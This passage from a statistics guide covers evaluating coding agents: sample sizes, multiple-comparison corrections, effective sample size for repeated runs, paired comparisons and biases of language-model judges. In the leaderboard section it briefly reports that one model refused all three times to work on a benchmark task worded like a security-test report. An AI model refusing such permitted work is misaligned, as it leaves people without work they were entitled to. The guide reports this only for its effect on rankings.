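$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a power of 80 percent, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, as in the formula for sweeps. For success rates of 80 and 60 percent, the numerator is (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632)² ≈ 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so each model needs about 82 runs.

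The formula describes an approximate test that is less cautious than Fisher's. A standard correction for Fisher's test multiplies $n$ by $\tfrac14\left(1+\sqrt{1+4/(n\,|p_1-p_2|)}\right)^2$:

| True rates | Runs per model | Runs per model with Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 72 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 91 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 219 |
| 95% and 90% | 435 | 474 |

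Exact calculations roughly agree with the formula. For success rates of 80 and 40 percent, the formula gives 23 runs per model. Fay and Hunsberger found that exact tests of Boschloo's type reach a power of 73 percent with 20.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $5.55 per run on BackendForge, so 82 runs would cost about $455 and 435 runs about $2,400.

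*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends calculating the sample size from the smallest difference that would change the decision. Using the hoped-for difference usually gives too small a sample. The paper also advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, since this mostly restates the p-value. Power calculated this way is always low when the observed difference is small and high when it is large.

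An evaluator who only has to pick a model needs far fewer runs. If the models' success rates are 80 and 60 percent and each model gets 20 runs, the better one leads in roughly 90 percent of such comparisons. Most of the other 62 runs are needed to show convincingly that the lead wasn't chance.

### Comparing more than two models

Each additional model is another chance for a lucky streak. Suppose six models all have a true success rate of 70 percent. Each scores 5/5 with a probability of 0.168, so the probability that at least one does is

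$$1-(1-0.168)^6 \approx 0.67$$

In two out of three such comparisons, at least one model has a perfect score even though it is no better than the others. A perfect score is therefore less impressive when it is the highest of six models' scores than when the evaluator tested only one model.

The Bayesian probability needs a similar adjustment. Suppose model A scores 5/5 and five other models each score 3/5. With uniform priors again, the probability that A is better than a given one of them is 91 percent, but the probability that it is better than all five is only 74 percent.

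Significance tests have the same problem. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six succeed 70 percent of the time, Fisher's test gives a false positive for any given pair 1.2 percent of the time, but for at least one of the 15 pairs 11 percent of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If each of $m$ tests has a false-alarm risk of at most $0.05/m$, the risk of at least one false alarm is at most 5 percent. For 15 pairs, the threshold is 0.0033. With five runs per model, Fisher's test cannot give a p-value below 0.0079, so no pair could be significant, even if one model succeeded in all five runs and the other failed in all five. Boschloo's test could find a significant difference, but only for 5/5 against 0/5.

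Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the risk of any false alarm just as well as Bonferroni, whose main advantage is that it is easier to explain.

Running fewer tests helps more. If the evaluator only wants to know whether any of five new models beats the current one, five comparisons are enough and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.01. A single test of whether all six models have the same rate needs no correction, but it doesn't show which model is better.

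When correcting for multiple comparisons, the evaluator should count every comparison they would have reported if it had turned out well. Someone who compares two models on overall success, on each of five stages and on two optional checks has run eight tests. The main comparison needs no correction if the evaluator names it beforehand and treats the rest as exploratory.

### When a difference is not significant

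Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Talk Isn't Code* that a few runs can mislead. They asked 15 models to act as network software in a conversation and then to write the same software as a program, and they attacked both. One example was a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address for a website's name. In that role, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared after one repetition to become more vulnerable as it received more security instructions. After three repetitions, it became less vulnerable with more instructions, as the other models did.

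*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar case, in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 points on a set of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300-point lead on one task. That lead came from a single unusually low score. After three runs of each configuration, the lead on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035.

Even with three repetitions, Li and colleagues could not establish some large differences. With the full security instructions, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5's DNS resolver succeeded 42 percent of the time in conversation and 15 percent against its programs. Fisher's test gave p = 0.064 for this 27-point gap. This was the smallest p-value of any model in that comparison, so correcting for the number of models would further weaken the evidence.

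In separate experiments, Li and colleagues changed the written specification and ran about ten tests, so the Bonferroni threshold was about 0.005. Adding a missing security rule reduced the success of one attack from 42 of 42 attempts to 13 of 38 (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹), well below the threshold. Deleting an existing rule seemed to weaken the programs in general, but the p-values of 0.049 and 0.015 were above the threshold, so Li and colleagues report this only as an observation.

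A high p-value does not show that there is no difference. Li and colleagues also added a worked example to a rule that models sometimes failed to follow, and the attack succeeded in 2 of 12 runs both before and after the change (p = 1). They take this as a sign that the models have trouble implementing the rule even when it is clearly stated, although they warn elsewhere that such results mean "no detectable change", not "no change". The experiment had little chance of showing an improvement, because even if the example had stopped every attack, comparing 2/12 with 0/12 would have given p = 0.48.

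A tie is similarly weak evidence of equality. If two models both score 5/5, the 95 percent Bayesian interval for the difference between their success rates runs from −36 to +36 points. To show that two models are about equally good, the evaluator has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough runs for the whole interval to fall within that margin. If both models succeed 80 percent of the time and the margin is 10 points, about 123 runs per model are enough only if the observed rates happen to be equal.

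## More runs of one task or more tasks

Five successes in five runs of the bookkeeper's tool are evidence that the model can build that tool, but little evidence that it could also build an invoice generator or a payroll calculator, since it may just be good with bank files.

An accounting firm that needs a new copy of the spending tool for every client should run that one workflow repeatedly, because only repeated runs can measure its success rate. A firm choosing a model for a year of varied small projects wants the average success rate across such projects, so it has to try many tasks. Some buyers care only about a fixed list, such as the ten tools they need this year, and can test all ten, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only run-to-run noise matters in that case.

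### Why new tasks add more than repeats

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ tasks at random from all the workflows of interest and runs the model $T$ times on each. The score of run $j$ on task $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all such workflows, $a_i$ is how much easier or harder than average task $i$ is for this model, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation between identical runs. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of $a_i$ between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of $e_{ij}$ within a task. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the tasks' success rates $p_i$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

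The mean of all the runs contains the average of $n$ values of $a_i$ and of $nT$ values of $e_{ij}$. Averaging $k$ independent values divides their variance by $k$, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

With a total of $B = nT$ runs, the last term is $\sigma_w^2/B$ however the runs are divided between tasks and repeats. Only the first term depends on the division, and it shrinks with every added task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance this way for language model evaluations. In its example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a second run of every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

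The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

At $\rho = 1$, all runs of a task end the same way, so repeats add nothing. At $\rho = 0$, all tasks are equally hard for the model, and a repeat is worth as much as a new task. Rewriting the variance in terms of $\rho$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs (one each on different tasks) that would be equally informative about workflows of this kind:

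$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

Ten tasks with five runs each and a correlation of 0.5 give 50/3, or about 17. Even with endless repeats, ten tasks could never be worth more than $n/\rho = 20$ independent runs. The table divides 50 runs in different ways, for a model with an average success rate of 60 percent and a correlation of 0.5:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size | Standard error |
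|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 35 points |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| 25 | 2 | 33 | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7 |

For a buyer who cares only about the tasks in the test, the standard error is about 5 points in every row.

Real data also favor adding questions over repeating them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls to add questions first and reworded prompts second.

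There are two reasons to repeat some runs anyway. The first is that, without repeats, the evaluator can't tell how much identical runs vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score with a fifth of the runs, but an evaluator who has seen only one run per task doesn't know whether they agree.

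The other reason is that tasks cost money to write. If a new task with its specification and hidden tests costs $c_t$ and one run costs $c_r$, the standard error for a given budget is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per task. With a correlation of 0.5, tasks that cost \$125 to write and runs that cost \$5, this gives five runs per task. When a suitable benchmark already exists, $c_t$ is close to zero, and the evaluator should use all its tasks before repeating any.

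### How strongly runs of one task agree

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation with up to 64 runs per question. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which require reasoning and tools, and 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

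| Model (with web search) | Questions | Success rate | Correlation | Worth of ten tasks, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GAIA, hardest level | 6.6% | 0.30 | 23 runs |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, hardest level | 44.2% | 0.63 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, easiest level | 62.3% | 0.77 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 17 |

Repeating questions did little to narrow the interval for GPT-5's success rate on FRAMES. After 3,200 runs on 50 questions, the interval was still 69 to 86 percent, or about 8.5 points either way. One run of each of the 50 questions would have given a margin of about 12 points. One run of all 824 questions would have given a margin of about 3 points with about a quarter as many runs.

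Mustahsan and colleagues treat the correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. That advice is doubtful because the correlation also depends on how much the tasks differ. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o has a low correlation of 0.30, mainly because it fails almost all of them, which leaves little difference between tasks. GPT-5 has a higher correlation on these questions, even though its variance between identical runs, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for GPT-4o.

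The correlation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 after two runs per question and fell to 0.30 after 64. This is probably because the formula uses the variance of the observed task averages as $\sigma_b^2$, and that variance includes $\sigma_w^2/T$ from run-to-run noise. An evaluator with two to five runs per task should subtract $\sigma_w^2/T$ before calculating the correlation.

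### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If both models attempt the same tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels out, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose models A and B each build ten small tools five times:

| Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's successes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
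| B's successes | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 10 |

A leads by 10 successes in 50 runs, or 20 points. A paired analysis uses the ten differences in the bottom row. These have a standard deviation of 0.25 when expressed as shares of five runs, so the standard error of their mean is 0.25/√10, or 7.9 points. With the multiplier for ten observations (2.26), the interval for A's lead is 2 to 38 points. If A and B had attempted different sets of ten tools with the same results, the interval would be −14 to 54 points.

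Treating each model's 50 runs as independent also gives an interval of about 2 to 38 points, but only because two errors happen to offset each other. Ignoring the similarity between runs on the same task makes the interval too narrow, while ignoring the pairing makes it too wide. Only the first error affects the interval for A's own success rate of 74 percent. The margin is 24 points with the ten tools as the sample, but 12 if the 50 runs are wrongly treated as independent.

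A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks also accounts for the grouping of runs by task. Each time it draws a tool, it includes all ten runs of that tool, five by A and five by B. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of A's leads in the new samples. Resampling single runs would ignore the link between runs of the same task. With only ten tools, the bootstrap interval is again too narrow (roughly 5 to 35 points), so the calculation from the ten differences is safer.

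When tasks come in groups, such as several bugs from one project, the groups likewise become the units of analysis. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

Pairing changes how much repeats are worth. Once the shared difficulty of the tasks has cancelled out, what remains is mostly run-to-run noise, and repeats reduce that. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this has a large effect on the smallest difference that would be significant:

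| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 |

The effective sample size formula also works for differences between models. Wang tracked two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to run-to-run noise, giving a correlation of 1/37. Ten tasks with five runs each are then equivalent to 45 independent runs instead of 17. For less closely related models on a set of mathematics problems, the ratio was typically below one half, which makes the same design equivalent to at least 28. For the same total number of runs, new tasks are still never worse than repeats, but an evaluator who has run out of tasks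 can gain a lot from repeats when comparing two similar models.

### Leaderboards read by task

A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which has 89 tasks and at least five runs of each per agent, compared the 26 agents by resampling whole tasks. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 did not differ significantly, and the agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62 and 67 percent. Agents further apart in the ranking were much easier to distinguish, and only 23 percent of all 325 pairs showed no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

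The agents were fairly consistent across runs of the same task, with correlations ($\rho$) of 0.5 to 0.8, so the main problem was having only 89 tasks. Counting all 52,104 runs as independent made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should have been. This fits the formula for five runs per task, where the correct interval is $\sqrt{1+4\rho}$ times as wide as one that assumes independent runs, or 1.7 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.0 times at 0.8.

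The margins on the Terminal-Bench website's leaderboard for version 2.1 probably describe only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The leaderboard gives Codex with GPT-5.5 a score of 83.4 ± 2.2 percent and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 a score of 83.1 ± 2.0 percent. For 89 tasks with five runs each, a 95 percent margin that allows for the choice of tasks would be 6 to 7 points at these correlations.

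*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Writebook, an application built with the Ruby on Rails web framework, and ran each model three times per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs, and Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each succeeded in 57. Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat such a score as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise either way, not as 63 independent trials.

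Their advice slightly undercounts the observations, since three runs of each of 21 tasks are worth about 32 independent runs at a correlation of 0.5. It also understates the noise, because 5 points is roughly one standard error for a score of 92 percent from 21 observations, and a 95 percent margin would be about twice as wide.

Fable 5's ranking depended heavily on one task. It refused all three times to work on a task worded like a report from a security test. Without that task, it would have succeeded in 57 of 60 runs (95 percent) and taken first place. The three refusals add little more information than one would have. All eight models in the first round solved six of the 21 tasks in every run, so the other fifteen determined the ranking. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since removed such saturated tasks from their benchmark, in version 4.0.

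### Which tasks carry the noise

Nguyen's data on an unchanged Gemma 4 agent show the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions, and it succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Across all eight attempts, it always solved 10 of the tasks and never solved 83, so all the run-to-run variation came from the other 35.

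Because so few tasks were uncertain, the total was fairly stable. Nguyen estimated a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point for the success rate, against 1.75 points if all 512 runs were independent draws with the same probability. Variation within tasks was therefore about a third of the total variance, and the correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.66. The effective sample size formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for the agent's success rate on other tasks of this kind, three times the run-to-run standard deviation. Even 3 points is too low, because tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed and fail together.

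The two uncertainties can lead to different conclusions. A modified agent later succeeded in 118 of 512 runs on these tasks, while the original succeeded in 97 in the same session. The gap of 21 runs is 2.9 times its run-to-run standard deviation, so the agents very probably differ on these 128 tasks. But when Nguyen treated the 19 repositories as the units of analysis, the one-sided p-value was 0.04, above the preset limit of 0.025, so the data did not establish that the gain would carry over to other repositories.

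Giving every task the same number of repeats wastes runs when only a few tasks are uncertain. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses earlier results to predict which tasks vary most from run to run and gives those tasks more repeats, while running every task at least once. With average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance by an average of 13 to 34 percent compared with equal repeats. The gain may be smaller with five runs per task, because there are far fewer repeats to move between tasks.

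### When five runs are enough

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for running each task five times. It tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. In each task, the agent could find a published specialist model and write the code to use it. The study varied the information in the request, the reasoning setting, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. This produced 432 configurations, each run five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

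A single run was a poor guide to whether a configuration would finish a task, because in 42 percent of cases the configuration finished in some of its five runs but not in others. That share ranged from 18 to 72 percent across tasks.

For the runs that did finish, Wiedmann and colleagues calculated how well average scores distinguish the configurations. The groups in their intraclass correlation are configurations attempting the same task, so a high value means that the configurations differ a lot compared with run-to-run noise. The reliability of an average over $n$ runs is the share of the variance in those averages that reflects real differences:

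$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A common threshold for good reliability is 0.8. Pooling the three tasks in which the specialist model beats the language model alone, the correlation was 0.39. Five runs then have a reliability of 0.76, and reaching 0.8 takes 6.2 runs. If one leaves out runs whose scores were barely better than a trivial answer, the correlation is 0.46, five runs have a reliability of 0.81, and 4.7 are enough. The study's recommendation of about five runs rests on these figures, but the number varies between tasks:

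| Task | Runs needed, all finished runs | Runs needed, genuine attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Finding promoter regions in DNA | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Predicting RNA structure | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Estimating redshift | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Answering astronomy questions | 9.6 | 54.0 |

These figures cover only the scores of finished runs. About a fifth of all runs timed out and received no score, so the study doesn't show that five runs are enough to compare how often configurations finish.

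Within that limit, the result is useful for ranking a varied set of configurations. If the configurations' true scores and the noise are both normally distributed, a reliability of 0.81 means that running each configuration five times puts two randomly chosen configurations in the right order 86 percent of the time. Running each one once does so 74 percent of the time.

The astronomy questions show what happens when the configurations are alike. Nearly every run used the same weak specialist model, so the scores hardly differed, and 54 runs would be necessary to tell the configurations apart. Solving the formula for a reliability of 0.8 gives

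$$n = \frac{4(1-\rho)}{\rho} = \frac{4\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is now the variance between configurations. If the configurations were only half as spread out, the 4.7 runs would become 19, even with the same noise in each run.

Most of the 432 configurations were very different from one another. Some agents had only the task description, while others had a complete recipe for solving the task. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how far the average score moved between the best and worst setting of each factor, in units of the run-to-run standard deviation. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/5} = 0.63$ such units, which gives the chance that the better of two configurations comes out ahead:

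| What differs | Gap, in run-to-run standard deviations | Chance that five runs each rank them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the request | 1.5–1.9 | 99% or more |
| Size of the language model | 0.2–1.3 | 61–98% |
| Reasoning setting | 0.2–0.3 | 61–68% |
| Time limit | 0.1–0.3 | 59–66% |
| Instructions to check the answer | 0.1 | 55–58% |

The ranges cover the three pooled tasks. Five runs reliably separate an agent with a full recipe from one without, but for the smaller differences they are not much better than chance. The study could measure small effects because it averaged over many configurations. For example, each of the three language models had 720 runs on every task.

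Two strong models with the same harness and request may well be as close as the configurations in the lower rows. For example, success rates of 80 and 60 percent differ by about 0.45 run-to-run standard deviations, so telling them apart takes about 82 runs per model.

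## Separating artifact quality from noise

Two successful runs can produce programs of very different quality. One version of the bookkeeper's tool may have 150 tidy lines, while another passes the same checks with 900 lines that are hard to maintain. If two models succeed about equally often, the choice between them may depend on the quality of their programs, but a quality score depends partly on luck in the run and partly on the grader.

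### What each kind of grade can detect

Hidden tests measure a program's behaviour. A quality score can be the share of tests the program passes in a set larger than the required checks. Tests can't show whether code is readable, and tests that are too narrow penalise good programs. The test review for *SWE-sweep* (2026), a bug-fixing benchmark, flagged tests that required the exact wording of a new error message or called a helper function found only in the original fix.

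The agent's own tests are weaker evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined speed improvements that coding agents wrote and open-source projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests delivered with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change worked.

Static measures are taken from the code without running it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) uses lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts leftover TODO notes, lines over 120 characters, comments, branches and levels of indentation. These counts are always the same for the same code, so they add no random grading error, but they may be poor measures of quality. A tool that ignores malformed lines has fewer branches than one that handles them, so it looks simpler.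 Code can also be formally valid and still wrong. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that dividing work among several agents reliably made the syntax of formal system models more valid, but whether it made their content more accurate depended on the language model.

A written scoring guide, or rubric, can cover things that tests and counts can't, such as whether error messages help the user. It should define what earns each score. For example, error handling could earn 20 points if the message identifies the line and the problem, 10 if it identifies only the line, and 0 if the program stops without explanation. If the rubric lists only "Error handling, 0 to 20 points", graders have to invent their own scale.

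The scoring guide can matter more than the number of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments by language models of answers to general questions. With a generic guide, differences between the systems accounted for 4.8 percent of the score variance. With the benchmark's own guide, which had a 1–10 scale and reference answers, they accounted for 8.4 percent on the same questions, and the number of judges needed for reliable scores fell from 18 to 3.

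Different grades can produce different rankings. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, had four agents build web applications from designs. They compared screenshots with the design and tested whether the buttons, menus and other controls worked:

| Agent | Visual similarity | Behaviour | Controls in the right place and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.853 | 0.283 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.818 | 0.330 | 0.251 |
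| Claude Opus | 0.764 | 0.336 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.715 | 0.313 | 0.233 |

GPT-5.5 came first on looks and last on function, so an evaluator should report such scores separately.

### Grading without labels

Knowing which model wrote a program can influence the person or language model applying the scoring guide. To prevent this, evaluators can copy each artifact into a folder with a random code, remove the agent's name from comments, commit messages and settings files, and shuffle the artifacts of all models together. Including some artifacts twice, under different codes, shows how much the grader's scores vary for the same artifact.

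Labels that say where an answer came from can bias a language model judge in either direction. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers to programming problems, one of them verified as correct. In one experiment, a note attributed the correct answer, shown first, to "the well-known model AlphaCode2" and the other to an anonymous system. This raised a GPT judge's accuracy on code repairs from 83 to 86 percent but lowered it on unit tests from 77 to 63 percent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports bias in both directions when labels present an answer as the judge's own or another model's.

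Letting the judge inspect the artifact doesn't fully prevent biased scores. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had moved 21 files. With a biasing cue added to its prompt, the judge confirmed the same fact but marked the requirement as unmet and scored the run 45 percent.

### How language-model judges go wrong

A judge may not repeat its own verdict. Zhao and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice under identical conditions and counted how often the verdict was the same:

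| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

Two judges choosing at random between two options would agree 50 percent of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two small OpenAI models as judges and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 repeats to have a 95 percent chance of getting the same majority verdict as all 50. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with clearer differences should need fewer repeats.

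Verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. When Zhao and colleagues added a note that the first answer had a confident, constructive tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on code generation rose from 59 to 86 percent. But its accuracy when the second answer was correct fell from 44 to 8 percent, because it nearly always chose the first.

Presentation order affects pairwise judgments even without such notes. The same model picked the correct program 61 percent of the time when that program was shown first and 44 percent when it was shown second. Anand found that a system's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first. Evaluators who compare artifacts in pairs should therefore show each pair in both orders. Scoring each artifact separately avoids the problem.

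The evidence that judges favour their own output is mixed:

- In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges of customer-service conversations significantly favoured their own model family, GPT-5 much less than the others.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference when GPT-5.4 judged how agents used tools.
- *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested judges on unlabelled code and found no significant self-preference once it had removed differences in surface style.

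The last result suggests that judges of code respond mainly to style. In that study, Claude chose documented solutions over DeepSeek's terser ones 76 percent of the time, and a neutral judge did so nearly as often, at 70 percent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also reports that judges overrate clear names, tidy structure and comments, and give too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. Tests are therefore a better way to check correctness, and judges are better used for qualities that tests can't measure.

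An LLM judge may not share developers' preferences. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges against developers' choices between two pieces of code. The best judges matched the developers only 6 to 18 percent above chance. For programming help in a chat, judges preferred longer explanations and people preferred shorter ones. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current. People did not fully agree with each other either. On 30 examples of each kind, the annotators' majority choice matched the original user's 67 to 83 percent of the time.

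### Model, run and grading error

The score that grading $k$ gives to run $i$ of model $m$ has three parts:

$$Y_{mik} = \mu_m + r_{mi} + g_{mik}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's long-run average on this task, $r_{mi}$ is how much better or worse this run's artifact is than that average, and $g_{mik}$ is the grading error. If the last two have standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the average over $n$ runs with $k$ gradings each has a standard error of

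$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{nk}}$$

To estimate the two standard deviations, grade each artifact several times without labels. Suppose model A's five tools receive these scores out of 100:

| Tool | Three gradings | Mean | Variance of the gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62, 70, 66 | 66 | 16 |
| 2 | 83, 77, 89 | 83 | 36 |
| 3 | 75, 61, 71 | 69 | 52 |
| 4 | 94, 88, 82 | 88 | 36 |
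| 5 | 59, 62, 71 | 64 | 39 |

The last column averages 35.8, so the grading error is about $\sqrt{35.8} \approx 6$ points. The five means average 74 and have a variance of 116.5, of which grading error contributes 35.8/3 = 11.9. Subtracting it leaves 104.6, so the run-to-run standard deviation is about 10 points. An estimate from five runs is rough, but pooling estimates from several models makes it steadier.

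Repeated gradings must be independent. Anand's first attempt failed because the service between the researcher and the judges stored earlier answers, so 99.8 percent of repeated gradings came back identical and the grading error would have appeared to be zero. Each grading also needs a fresh session so that the judge can't see its earlier score.

With $\sigma_r = 10$ and $\sigma_g = 6$, the standard error for five runs graded once is $\sqrt{136/5} = 5.2$ points. The last column shows how far apart two models' averages must be for a t-test to find a significant difference:

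| Runs per model | Gradings per artifact | Standard error of one model's mean | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 15.4 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

Regrading can't replace new runs, because it shrinks only the second term of the formula. Adding five runs helps far more than grading the existing five artifacts ten more times.

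The 17 points are calculated from the standard error of the difference between the two models' means, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, $\sqrt{27.2+27.2} = 7.4$ points. Two groups of five leave eight degrees of freedom, for which the t-distribution multiplier is 2.306, and 2.306 × 7.4 ≈ 17. This assumes that the observed spread equals the expected one. If the true difference is exactly 17 points, the test will detect it only about half the time, and 80 percent power requires a true difference of about 24 points.

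A common mistake is to treat all 15 gradings of each model as independent observations. This gives a standard error of 3.0 instead of 4.7, so a gap of 9 points looks significant.

Regrading is still worthwhile when it is cheap. If a run costs $c_r$ and a grading costs $c_g$, the formula for the best number of runs per task also gives the best number of gradings per artifact:

$$k = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_g}}$$

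If each run costs \$5 and each grading by a language model costs 10 cents, this gives about four gradings. If a programmer charges \$50 per grading, one is enough.

### Why one judge is not enough

A judge can also overrate every artifact from one model by a few points, perhaps because of how that model writes comments. Regrading with the same judge doesn't reveal or reduce this bias. Using the same judge for both models doesn't remove it either, although that does cancel out the judge's general strictness.

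Suppose these likings vary between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points for each model. One judge then adds $5^2$ to the variance of each model's mean, while $J$ judges with independent tastes add $5^2/J$. For five runs per model, the standard error of the difference becomes:

| Grading plan | Gradings in total | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 10 | 10.2 |
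| One judge, three times | 30 | 9.7 |
| Three judges, once each | 30 | 7.8 |
| Five judges, each grading one artifact per model | 10 | 8.0 |

The last plan requires no more grading than the first and is almost as good as having three judges grade everything. It adapts a method from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), which rotated five judges across answers to general questions. With five gradings per question, a single judge chose a different top model from the full panel 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for rotating judges. The Qwen model tied for first place when it was the only judge, but the panel ranked it last.

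Judges differ more on some material than on others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found about 13 times as much variance between judges as between repeat gradings by one judge. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, random variation in the judge's scores was small, but repeated conversations with the same agent did vary. Adding judges can't remove a bias they all share, such as favoring long comments.

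### Correcting a judge with human grades

Comparing the judge with people can reveal a shared bias. Arawjo's evalstats package uses a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores all $N$ artifacts, and people grade a random sample of $n$ of them. If $f_i$ is the judge's score and $h_i$ the human one, the simplest corrected mean is

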